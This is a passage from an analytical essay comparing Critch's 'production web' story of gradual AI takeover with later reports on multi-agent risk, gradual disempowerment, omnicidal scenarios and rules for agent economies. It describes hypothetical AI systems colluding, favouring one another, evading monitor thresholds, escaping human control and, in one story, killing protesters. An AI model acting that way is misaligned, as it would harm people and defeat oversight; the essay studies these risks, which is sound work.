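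The gap is far too large to be chance, but the report describes no runs with two American-trained or two Indian-trained models. Such runs are needed to show how much of the failure came from the conflicting rules, because the extra training may have made both models worse drivers in general. The experiment still makes a good case against testing AI systems one at a time, since each model could have passed a driving test in its own country.

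The example of the two cars is a poor guide to the production web, because the companies in Critch's story communicate very well. The cars have the same goal, and a single message between them would have cleared the road. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says this kind of failure will probably become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse.

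Another experiment bears on Critch's warning that tiny imperfections multiply. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every round. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining accuracy per round. The errors compounded because each rewrite started from the previous one. Companies that trade with one another don't copy one another like this, so the experiment doesn't show that their faults would also build up along a chain of deals.

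### What the report cites

The reference list includes three works with Critch as first author: ARCHES, the 2023 taxonomy TASRA, and the 2022 paper on institutions that read each other's rules. It does not include *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The authors did not object to forum posts in general, since they cite at least three from the Alignment Forum, one of them by Christiano and two colleagues.

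Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES in their introduction and again in their chapter on safety, both times for the point that aligning each agent with its own principal isn't enough. They also cite TASRA in the safety chapter, for an eventual "loss of control". In section 1.3, on related work, they credit both papers with "illuminating vignettes of possible catastrophes" and add that they want more concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

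The report refers to the production web only indirectly, by mentioning the vignettes in TASRA, which include it. It brings up these vignettes mainly to explain what it does differently, and it does not name the production web or retell any of the story.

Where the report's ideas resemble those in TASRA, it usually cites other sources. Its discussion of how responsibility becomes diffuse when many parties are involved cites research on human groups, including a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies. Its discussion of AI systems' tendency to favour one another cites recent experiments with language models. Michael Dennis, who wrote the 2022 paper with Critch and Russell, advised on parts of the report, but Critch is neither an author nor named in the acknowledgements.

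Hammond and colleagues say that the work most similar to theirs is Manheim's (2019) classification in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Manheim starts from the fact that an agent usually pursues a metric that only imperfectly represents its real goal. Failures occur when the agent has too simple an understanding of what the others are doing. Agents may jointly change a system in ways none of them expected (accidental steering), or get in each other's way despite compatible goals (coordination failure). An agent may also exploit gaps in a victim's understanding of the world, feed the victim false or filtered data, or take over the computer the victim runs on.

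Manheim gives a small mathematical model for most of these. In one, each agent i raises a quantity xᵢ, the only quantity it can see. The agents' real goal, which they all share, is worth a + Σxᵢ while the total Σxᵢ is at most a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ above that. Suppose there are ten companies, a is 0 and T is 100. If each company produces 10, the goal is worth 100. If each raises its output to 11, the goal is worth −110, although every company's own figure has improved by 10%.

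If xᵢ is a company's output and the goal is what its owners really want, the model allows a compromise between Critch's and Christiano's views. The software serves its owners well while total output is low, but starts to fail them when the total passes T, even though the software has not changed. Either a better metric or an agreement to stay below T would prevent this, so whether to call it an alignment failure or a coordination failure is largely a difference in terminology.

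In another of Manheim's models, rivalry wastes resources. Agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids, and whatever they bid is no longer available for using it. If two agents start with 10 units each and bid the same amount, each gets half the resource. But each has 9 units left to use its half if both bid 1, and only 5 if both bid 5. Critch's tolerable level of competitive pressure has no unit, and wasted effort of this kind might serve as one.

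Manheim's paper is older than Critch's stories, so these parallels don't come from the stories. Its definition of failure also fits the stories imperfectly, since an agent fails only if its own outcome suffers. Companies that prosper while people starve would not be failing unless their owners' losses count as the companies' own. Hammond and colleagues find Manheim's approach helpful but say that it can't neatly capture every risk factor.

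### The story matched with the taxonomy

Most steps of the production web story have some counterpart in the report:

| Step in the story | Nearest entry | Some of the research it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Companies automate to keep up with rivals | Introduction; selection pressures | Evolutionary game theory; simulations of selection |
| Automated companies prefer one another | Network rewiring, under network effects | Monitoring who deals with whom; simulations of how agents choose partners |
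| Boards can't agree to slow down | Commitment and trust | Identifiers and reputations for agents; monitoring that protects privacy |
| Business moves too fast for oversight | Feedback loops, under destabilising dynamics | Enforced pauses; limits on how often systems update |
| The web has an aim of its own | Emergent agency | Experiments in simulated economies; theories of group goals |
| Farmland and water run out | Social dilemmas, under conflict | Ways for agents to reward cooperation; norms |
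| Nobody is to blame | Accountability diffusion and liability, under implications | Methods of dividing blame among AI systems |

Hammond and colleagues treat the first step as a premise more than a risk. In their introduction, they predict that autonomous, adaptive agents will have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. They then focus on what happens among the agents once people have adopted them.

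Selection pressures are the risk factor closest to the production web, but a footnote distinguishes them from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing can adapt. For example, a shop whose software never changes is under competitive pressure if it loses customers to a cheaper rival. Selection begins when the owner replaces the software, or when the shop closes and newcomers copy its rival. The production web involves both pressures, because companies that hold back from automating lose business and automated ones take their place.

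The report's main concern is that selection will favour bad traits in AI agents, such as deceit or vengefulness. It describes an earlier account of AI risk, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as dealing mainly with competitive pressure on firms and states. The pressure in Critch's story also operates at that level, and the report shifts attention from there to the agents themselves.

Evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviours spread through a population, could still be applied to firms. Under frequency-dependent selection, a behaviour becomes more or less successful as it becomes more common. Automation would work this way if automated companies preferred automated partners. The theory also includes the intensity of selection, which is how quickly agents copy their more successful peers or how quickly users and developers replace agents. Researchers have measured it, but their results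 usually apply only to a particular population and domain. That may be enough for Critch, who wanted a separate answer for each domain of production.

#### Partners and promises

Network rewiring is the closest match to the production web stories in the report. The report suggests that AI systems may choose to deal with other AI systems because they are more available, faster, cheaper or more compatible, or out of bias. It mentions a harmless case in which bots meant to enliven an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the people. It also suggests that in world trade, cheap deals between machines could create so many new links between buyers and sellers that the whole network changes abruptly.

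The report proposes monitoring the number of interactions between people, between people and AI systems, and between AI systems alone. If the share between AI systems alone kept growing, that would be an early sign of a production web. But counting interactions doesn't measure dependence. A company might make 95% of its deals with AI systems and still close within a day if a human-run power station stopped supplying it.

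The boards' failure to agree falls under commitment and trust. A board that promised to keep its human checks would have to convince its rivals that it was doing so. Monitoring that confirmed this without revealing trade secrets could help. However, the authors warn that tools for making promises binding also make threats more believable. They expect private companies to do too little about such problems unless the companies adopt common rules.

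#### Speed and the flash crash

The report illustrates the danger of speed with the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the previous day. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs, which were active throughout, had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

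Early on, investigators found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a mistyped order, Compliance Week reported, and prices quickly bounced back. The staff of two regulators released their final findings on 30 September, according to *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page kept by the CFTC, the US futures regulator. It had taken them almost five months to explain a quarter of an hour of trading. Investigators in Critch's story would have a much harder job, because the companies leave no records that people can read.

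Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a pause, or a return to earlier strategies, whenever a system's behaviour crosses some threshold. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, and a temporary halt in trading was part of the response to the 2010 flash crash. These work because everybody watches the price and a few minutes without trading deprives hardly anyone of necessities. The production web has no comparable price, and its harm builds up over years, so a rule triggered by sudden changes might never take effect.

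#### A group with its own aims

Of the risks the report describes, emergent agency is closest to Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). It makes little sense to say that one termite wants to build a mound, but assuming that a colony wants one predicts the colony's behaviour well. The report applies the same test, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to groups of AI systems. One hypothetical example is a group of moderation bots on a social network that each try to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts, but together steer users' political views.

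By this test, the production web would have the goal of maximising production if assuming that goal predicted the economy better than assuming only the aims of the separate companies. A researcher could compare the two sets of predictions in a simulated market. Critch advised against reading the stories as being about a hidden agent, but he also claimed that someone could foresee the ending without knowing the steps that led to it. The same comparison would test that claim.

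The authors want to know how robust such group behaviour is, and how it depends on the degree of competition, the agents' abilities and their diversity. The effect of diversity would be especially informative. Elsewhere, they warn that many agents may run on the same few models and so fail together, and they suggest using a wider range of models. That should help if the trouble comes from a shared flaw, such as a fault in management software that nearly every company has bought, but it should make little difference if Critch is right that the outcome doesn't depend on which agents carry out the steps.

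This part of the report also has the least evidence. The authors call the subject quite speculative, and it is the only risk factor or failure mode without its own case study. They know of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents. They also doubt that methods for finding a single system's goals can easily reveal those of a group, so inspecting every company's software might not reveal the production web's goal. The measures from the delegation games paper are one possible approach, but the authors admit these take a lot of computation and have not yet proved useful in practice.

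#### Resources and blame

In its discussion of social dilemmas, the report warns that companies may soon use AI agents to exploit or manage common resources, which the agents could quickly exhaust. Many of the remedies involve agents that reward one another for restraint. This makes sense for a fishery, because a fleet that ruins it will have nothing to catch next year. The machines in Critch's story don't eat or breathe, so they lose nothing when the farmland and oxygen run out, and they have no reason to reward one another for conserving either. They are more like a factory polluting a river that its owners don't drink from, so someone outside the group would have to penalize the damage.

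Two passages deal with harms that have no clear culprit. In the first, the authors note that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, so perhaps neither the developer nor the user of an agent is liable for a harm that neither intended or should have expected. In the second, they mention joint and several liability for harms that several agents cause together, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. A company in the production web would then have a reason to monitor its trading partners, as long as a court could still work out who had contributed to the harm.

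The other passage, on accountability diffusion, calls for methods of dividing credit and blame among AI systems, to give them an incentive to reduce the harm they do together. It concerns collaborations whose results nobody can trace to a single agent. TASRA's first type of risk is broader because it also covers the people who created the systems.

### The steps without an entry

The taxonomy does not include the slow handover of control. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans in the loop, but they have high-stakes decisions in mind, such as launching nuclear weapons. One of their examples is an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it. The boards in Critch's story never face such a decision, because they gradually stop meeting with the software.

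According to the report's safety chapter, small problems may be tolerable in isolation and still add up to something serious. This describes the handover quite well, but the passage is about faults in AI systems, whereas the boards' decisions to stop supervising are made by people.

The report also omits people's dependence on the production web. It advises making society more resilient, mainly by having critical systems fail gradually rather than all at once. It also discusses the power to intervene and switch systems off, using autonomous weapons as the model. It doesn't address what to do if switching them off would cause a famine, which is the final problem in the 2023 version of the story. A government worried about this might estimate every year how many weeks the country could feed itself without its automated companies, and check whether the number was falling.

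The authors discuss the closed loop as a whole in only one sentence, at the end of the chapter on emergent agency. They suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so much that self-preservation becomes a goal for the group. This leaves out the other half of the loop, in which companies stop needing people as customers, workers or suppliers, and none of the report's research directions would measure that. The authors cite TASRA for "loss of control", but they mention it in only part of a sentence and don't describe how it would come about.

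The scope rules explain much of this. There is no case study of an economy that runs without people, and company boards' decisions don't fit well into a technical perspective. But the report calls for real examples only "wherever possible", and its full chapter on emergent agency contains none, so it could have treated the closed loop in the same way.

### Studying the parts or the whole

The best defence of the report is that it gives researchers questions they can test. A doctoral student can't run an experiment on human extinction, but can measure whether purchasing agents pass over human sellers, or whether a speed limit makes a simulated market more stable, and the answer to either question could be no. Critch himself told his readers to start with multi-agent learning, where researchers work on problems of a similar scale.

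Critch might object that the danger in his stories came from how the parts combine. If he and tkgilbert are right that a market's structure matters more than the particular firms in it, researchers could solve one part after another and the same outcome could still come about in a different way, as it does in Critch's variants.

Hammond and colleagues know that the factors work together. In the talk on the early draft, Hammond described a conflict that begins because the agents have private information, escalates because they react to one another, and can't end because neither side trusts the other to keep a truce. The published report contains a similar example. But nearly every one of its research directions addresses only one factor, and it has no plan for combining the findings.

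Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and the blocked ambulance shows what such tests can miss. This criticism also counts against dividing the research by risk factor, because a researcher who studies one factor at a time could miss how the factors interact.

The open-ended simulations that the report recommends could help to show whether researchers can find serious risks by studying each feature of a system separately. As an invented example, take a simulated market in which companies copy their most successful rivals, prefer automated partners, and trade without any speed limit. A researcher can switch each of these three features on or off, which makes eight versions of the market. Suppose that the share of trade that involves no people stays below 20% in seven versions and reaches 90% only when all three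 features are on. Researchers who studied each feature separately would then have found three mild problems and missed the serious one. If the preference for automated partners raised the share to 80% by itself, studying the features separately would have been enough.

Such an experiment would be difficult. The report notes that running many copies of an advanced model is expensive, and that a simulation has to be realistic enough to predict anything but simple enough to analyse. It suggests training smaller models to stand in for the advanced ones. To simulate the production web, researchers would also have to include people who can lose their jobs, stop buying or vote for a shutdown, since a market made up only of automated companies would assume from the start that the companies can operate without people.

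## Other reports of 2025 and 2026 on economies and societies of AI agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could leave humanity permanently powerless even if no machine seizes power and no sudden jump in ability occurs. Six researchers published it in January 2025, a few weeks before the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks, which mostly leaves out people's gradual loss of any role. One of the six, Jan Kulveit, also co-wrote the Foundation's report, and another, David Krueger, had written ARCHES with Critch.

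### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and say that about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. People sometimes steer companies on purpose, through boycotts or strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without intending it matters more. For example, someone can buy a coffee because many strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyer is paid for work that somebody else needs. If AI does the work, wages stop reaching the people whose wants the economy serves.

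Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards things of no use to humans. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The bidding gives a reason for farmland to run out, which Critch's stories lack. People could become richer and hungrier at once. If, to use invented numbers, the economy grew 100-fold while people's share of all income fell from 100% to 2%, their total income would double. But if land rents rose as fast as the economy, that income would rent only a fiftieth as much land as before. Human landowners would collect the higher rents themselves, so much depends on who owns the land. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership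 would not protect people for long, just as England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting the industrial revolution in a strong position.

Wages would be a poor warning sign of this. In a simplified model adapted from work by two economists, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed someone to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Machines that write, recommend and consume culture would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour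 in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses its own revenue. The paper's evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less answerable. This is the most solid part of the argument because rentier states exist, but they don't all behave alike. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may outlast the state's dependence on its people, which helped to create them.

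Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct one another. A basic income, for example, would replace lost wages but make people dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

This bears on the dispute under Critch's 2021 post, where Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in long before companies starved anyone. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the change that frees companies from needing people also frees governments, so governments could lose their reason to step in just when people need them to. Kulveit and colleagues thank Shulman for conversations and feedback.

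### What the paper takes from Critch

Kulveit and colleagues cite ARCHES, TASRA and Critch's 2024 post on healthtech, but not the 2021 post. In their section on related work, they say of the risks in TASRA, "One of these matches ours", and quote three of that risk's four steps, including the one that names the production web. From the 2024 post they quote Critch's estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Critch placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

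This citation counts as a mention, because the word "matches" expresses agreement and the argument would stand without the citation. It is unusually informative for a mention, because Kulveit and colleagues' main idea is a broader version of TASRA's last step, the loss of any incentive to protect people. The citation doesn't show whether they got the idea from Critch and Russell or found it independently.

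These reports keep the competitive adoption of AI, the failure to agree on a slowdown and the loss of any need for people. They describe the closed loop more vaguely and extend it from a handful of industries to whole societies. They leave out the boards that cancel their meetings and the robust agent-agnostic process. The preference of automated companies for automated partners appears only in the quotation from TASRA.

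*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contains a flowchart of gradual loss of control that follows a newer scenario, gradual disempowerment, instead of the production web story. AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford to survive. The researchers classify this risk as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Their flowchart leaves out culture, the state and trade between automated companies. They conclude that much of the protection would have to come late in the sequence, by making sure that people's needs are met.

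### Competition and dependence

In these scenarios, people lose their work and their say because of competitive pressure, and nobody powerful has a reason to look after them later because the powerful no longer depend on them. Either condition can occur without the other. A restaurant on a crowded street faces heavy competition but still has to please its customers, while an oil-rich monarch may have no rivals at home and neglect everyone.

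Kulveit and colleagues put competitive pressure first among four economic incentives to adopt AI. The others are that software is cheap to copy while people take years to train, that labour law and payroll taxes burden human workers but not machines, and that people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. These three would apply even to a monopoly. Reducing competition to the "tolerable level" that Critch asked for would therefore slow the handover to AI without necessarily stopping it. Once companies no longer needed people, reducing competition wouldn't reverse that.

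Most of the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore aim to keep people useful or powerful. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The paper concedes that competition is an obstacle, because companies gain more by evading such rules the more the rules cost, and countries that adopt them may lose influence to countries that don't. It calls these measures stopgaps and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

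Their proposals for measurement are more definite:

| System | What researchers could track |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people made; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
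| State | The complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces |

This is progress on Critch and Russell's call to watch for production webs. But Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are, and without them nobody knows what reading should cause alarm. Their list also omits the share of output that people buy, although their argument begins with it. A long fall in that share would be a fairly direct sign that companies were ceasing to need customers. Government payments to households could hide the change, so researchers would have to count spending from wages separately.

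For the longer term, they suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed, better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and a new field called "ecosystem alignment" to study whole societies of people and machines. None of these proposals yet has a criterion for success.

### Objections and replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent and that an aligned AI might do better. The critic adds that society could deal with the problems as they emerge. This assumes that people keep the power to respond, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

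Others revived the argument that Kosoy and Christiano had made against the production web. Aligned AI systems would give good advice, so if they foresaw that some form of government would leave people powerless, they would warn people, who would choose a different one. A defender of the paper asked who would be able to choose. An AI might tell a citizen that the country needs a radical reform of its government, then add that it can't advise anyone on destabilising a government. This reply works better for states than for companies, because a citizen can't replace the state alone, while a board that receives a warning can replace its software the next day. The reply also doesn't show that voters would ignore such a warning while their votes still counted.

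One critic doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. The same doubt applies to Critch's stories, in which people still fail to act as the oxygen runs out.

On the EA Forum, where Kulveit (2025) shared *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view. His main example was again the aristocracy, whose decline during the industrial revolution few people now regret. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because aristocrats who lost their position could still take jobs, vote and marry into the new elite. The society that replaced theirs was made up of people and needed them. In the scenario at issue, machines do the work that people who lost power might otherwise have turned to.

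A reader of the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and named the passage on rentier states as one of the few that had them. Critch's stories, by contrast, have plenty of concrete detail but little evidence.

The most recent criticism comes from sociology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both include only feedback that makes things worse, and that people in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked movements, countermovements and open conflict. Expectations alone can have large effects, just as a rumour of insolvency can bankrupt a healthy bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a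 social upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before it arrives.

This criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to resist and give reasons why they might fail. It applies better to the production web, where most workers accept a generous retirement package and leave. Calling a process robust means that opposition will be too weak to stop it, and experimenters can use Jedlička's mechanisms to decide which kinds of opposition to include in a test. These mechanisms include mobilisation, emotional resistance to being pushed, and countries adopting AI at different speeds. Almost any process would look robust in a simulated economy where nobody strikes, boycotts or votes for a ban.

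### Critch's third version

Critch returned to extinction stories in September 2025 with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear that AI could kill everyone and ask how. They sort the possible answers into five categories by who intends to kill: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself, or no one (unintentional omnicide). They tell a story for each category.

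The paper cites TASRA and *Gradual Disempowerment* but not the 2021 post. It describes TASRA as a work in which "omnicide is not explicitly considered". TASRA does not use that word, but Critch and Russell named extinction as one way their production web could end. The paper cites TASRA only to place its new taxonomy beside the older one, so the citation is a mention.

The unintentional story still closely resembles the production web. Language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, some countries grant them legal rights, and AI politicians outperform human ones. By 2030, robots are joining the workforce as legal persons who earn their own money. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers and outnumber human voters. Landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people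 starve.

The solar panels on farmland illustrate the same mechanism as the bidding for land in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they make the last step much easier to follow than it was in the 2021 story. The new story leaves out the original's boards, management software and failed attempt to agree on a slowdown. Competitive pressure appears only in a detail about professionals who need a robot to keep up. People give up power mostly because they like the robots and think robots deserve rights, a different cause that would need a different remedy. The label "unintentional" is also debatable, since machines in the story kill human protesters.

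Self-sufficiency also appears in three of the four stories about intentional killing. In one, states that no longer need foreign trade have less to lose from a war. In another, robotics companies that can mine and manufacture for themselves become bold enough to fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen. In the third, which is about AI, the machines build an economy that doesn't need people, then harvest them and the rest of the biosphere for material and fuel. In the 2021 stories, a closed loop removed the companies' reason to protect people, and in these stories it also removes a restraint on actors who are prepared to kill them.

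Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no remedies. Preventing extinction requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, and they consider who that should be too political a question for their paper. This is consistent with Critch's 2021 rule of putting problems before solutions, but the third version of the story therefore gives engineers less to work on than either of the first two.

### Rules for a market of agents

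Two Google DeepMind papers describe something much closer to what people could build. Both cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's risk report but nothing by Critch, so although some of their ideas resemble the production web, there is no evidence that it influenced them.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents by whether they were designed deliberately or arose by accident, and by their permeability, the extent to which events in the agent economy affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect an accidental, highly permeable economy unless someone changes course. A crash among fast-trading agents could then spread to everyone else, much as the flash crash of 2010 spread through the stock market. They regard this as a collective action problem because no single company can make the boundary less permeable.

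A production web doesn't fit easily on this scale, because it is permeable in only one direction. The companies take farmland and water from the outside world, but the outside world can hardly affect the companies. To detect a production web, researchers would have to measure permeability in each direction separately.

Tomašev and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* only for the possibility that relying on AI assistants may cause "feelings of disempowerment or loss of purpose in humans". *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, is about an actual loss of power, which people might not feel.

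The first remedy is a separate currency that the agents could use, with controls on its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crisis would spread less easily. In Critch's first story, digital currencies prevent effective auditing. Here the same technology would make audits easier, because a tamper-proof ledger would record every transaction. The outcomes differ because of who designs the currency and who may read the ledger.

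The paper also proposes auctions modelled on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of equality. Every user's agent gets the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, and the result is fair if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ann values an hour on a fast computer at 80 credits and access to a database at 30, while Ben values them at 60 and 50. Ann buys the computer time for 60, and Ben buys the database access for 30. Ann's purchase and leftover credits are worth 80 + 40 = 120 to her, while Ben's would be worth 30 + 70 = 100 to her. Ben's are worth 50 + 70 = 120 to him, while Ann's would be worth 60 + 40 = 100 to him, so neither envies the other.

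Equal budgets would keep every person in the economy as a customer, a role people lose in the production web. But the budgets cover only what is for sale in the auction, and companies that could get land and energy elsewhere would not need to bid. The paper adds that more capable agents may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without an agent would have no say.

They recommend testing all this in small pilots first, including one in which agents would allocate water in a farming district. They don't mention Critch's stories, but such a pilot could show whether agents that trade efficiently also deplete a resource that people need, and which rules prevent it.

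#### Four layers of defence

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a different danger in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. They think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. For example, one agent finds company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third analyses them, and together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. If the network gained enough skills, it might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing.

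The paper retains several conditions of the production web, including fully automated firms, trade too fast for people to follow and responsibility too scattered to trace. It also describes competitive pressure, as careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and computing power. But the danger in the paper is a powerful collective mind, whereas Critch's companies could ruin everyone while remaining quite ordinary. Its argument leaves out people's dependence on the network and the loss of their role as customers.

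Tomašev and colleagues arrange their remedies in four layers: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several are specific enough to build:

| Remedy | How it would work | Likely effect on a production web |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner | Auditors could see who trades with whom, though the owner might be a company that no person directs |
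| Safety certificates | Certified agents can charge more | Companies would recover some of the cost of human checks, if buyers valued the certificate |
| Charges for harm | Agents pay for damage they do to others | Using up water or farmland would become expensive for every company |
| Forfeitable bonds | An agent deposits money before a risky task and loses it if an overseer finds malice or negligence | Little, because the companies are just doing business |
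| Circuit breakers | Sudden jumps in trade or hoarding of resources trigger higher fees, then limits, then a pause | Rapid growth would slow, but perhaps not gradual growth |

The bonds and the charges show why it matters whether someone is to blame for a harm. Suppose an agent can gain 1,000 by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. With a bond above 10,000, cheating loses money on average. In the production web nobody cheats, so no agent risks losing its bond, and the size of the bond makes no difference.

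A charge for harm can work without anyone identifying a culprit. If a company earns 10 from a unit of water whose loss costs other people 15, a charge of 15 makes the use unprofitable, whichever company it is and whatever goals its software has. Critch recommended this kind of remedy in 2021, one that acts on the process regardless of who carries it out. The paper's worked example is much more modest, a fee for agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text. Extending the idea to farmland would require someone to estimate the damage and a government willing to collect the charge even if companies threatened to move abroad. The paper calls for international standards so that agents have no safe havens, but it doesn't explain how to get countries to agree.

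The paper's monitoring proposal might be easier to adapt. It suggests searching the network of transactions for groups of agents that are becoming stable, tightly connected "intelligence cores". Investigators could use similar methods to look for groups of companies that buy more and more of their supplies from one another. Because agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold, the paper proposes keeping the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do.

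Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a machine's reasoning. Critch's stories suggest the opposite. Which is right depends on whether the agents stay in the regulated market. Companies that abandoned slow banks might also abandon a market with fees, checks and pauses, unless it offered something they couldn't get outside, such as enforceable contracts or access to human customers. The companies would need those customers less over time, so the rules would be strongest at the beginning, which is a good reason to introduce them early.

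Both papers also propose a way to deal with harm that no single party caused. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, just as company law holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. A court could then hold a production web itself liable, but it would first have to decide which companies belonged to the web. That would be difficult if the companies coordinated only by buying and selling.

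### When the overseers think alike

*Distributional AGI Safety* states that its four layers protect people well only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangers, all four miss one danger in 10,000. If they all miss the same dangers, they miss one in ten, the same as a single layer.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, is written for organisations that use several agents built on large language models. According to Everingham, in *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*, the report identifies six patterns of failure. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the work, lists an unreliable agent that derails a complex process, communication breakdowns that spread, shared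 blind spots, groupthink and coordination failures. Tiberio Caetano, who co-wrote the report, sums up its message by saying that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe as a group.

Critch and Krueger had made much the same point in 2020, but the resemblance doesn't show that they influenced the 2025 work, and the settings differ. According to Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, the 2025 work concerns environments where someone controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. No one has that control over a whole production web. Each company in it might control its own agents, so the techniques could make individual automated firms more reliable without changing the relations between them. That reliability might even lead firms to automate sooner.

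Gradient Institute's work in 2026 concentrates on shared blind spots. *Scaling Sameness* begins with the example of sending three engineers to check a bridge. Their agreement is reassuring because they are likely to make different mistakes, whereas AI agents that agree may share a mistake, especially if they run on the same model. The May newsletter *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026) applies this to AI systems that review other AI systems. The practical advice is that an organisation should not count extra copies of the same reviewer as extra protection, because redundancy requires diversity.

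This matters for the DeepMind proposals, in which automated overseers monitor the market and AI judges decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. A regulator could measure the problem by planting known violations and checking how much more often two overseers miss the same ones than they would if their errors were independent. An organisation that controls all its agents can fix a bad result by switching some reviewers to a different model. But competing companies would each choose their own model, and if one were the cheapest and fastest, competition would push most of them towards it.

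## Experiments on single steps of the story

Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole production web, but several of its steps depend on behaviour they can observe in existing AI systems. Researchers have asked models to choose between sellers, had groups of agents fish in a simulated lake, and replaced bankrupt agents with copies of profitable ones. Most of this work doesn't mention Critch's stories, so it is better evidence of whether their plot is plausible than of their uptake.

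### Whether AI systems prefer one another

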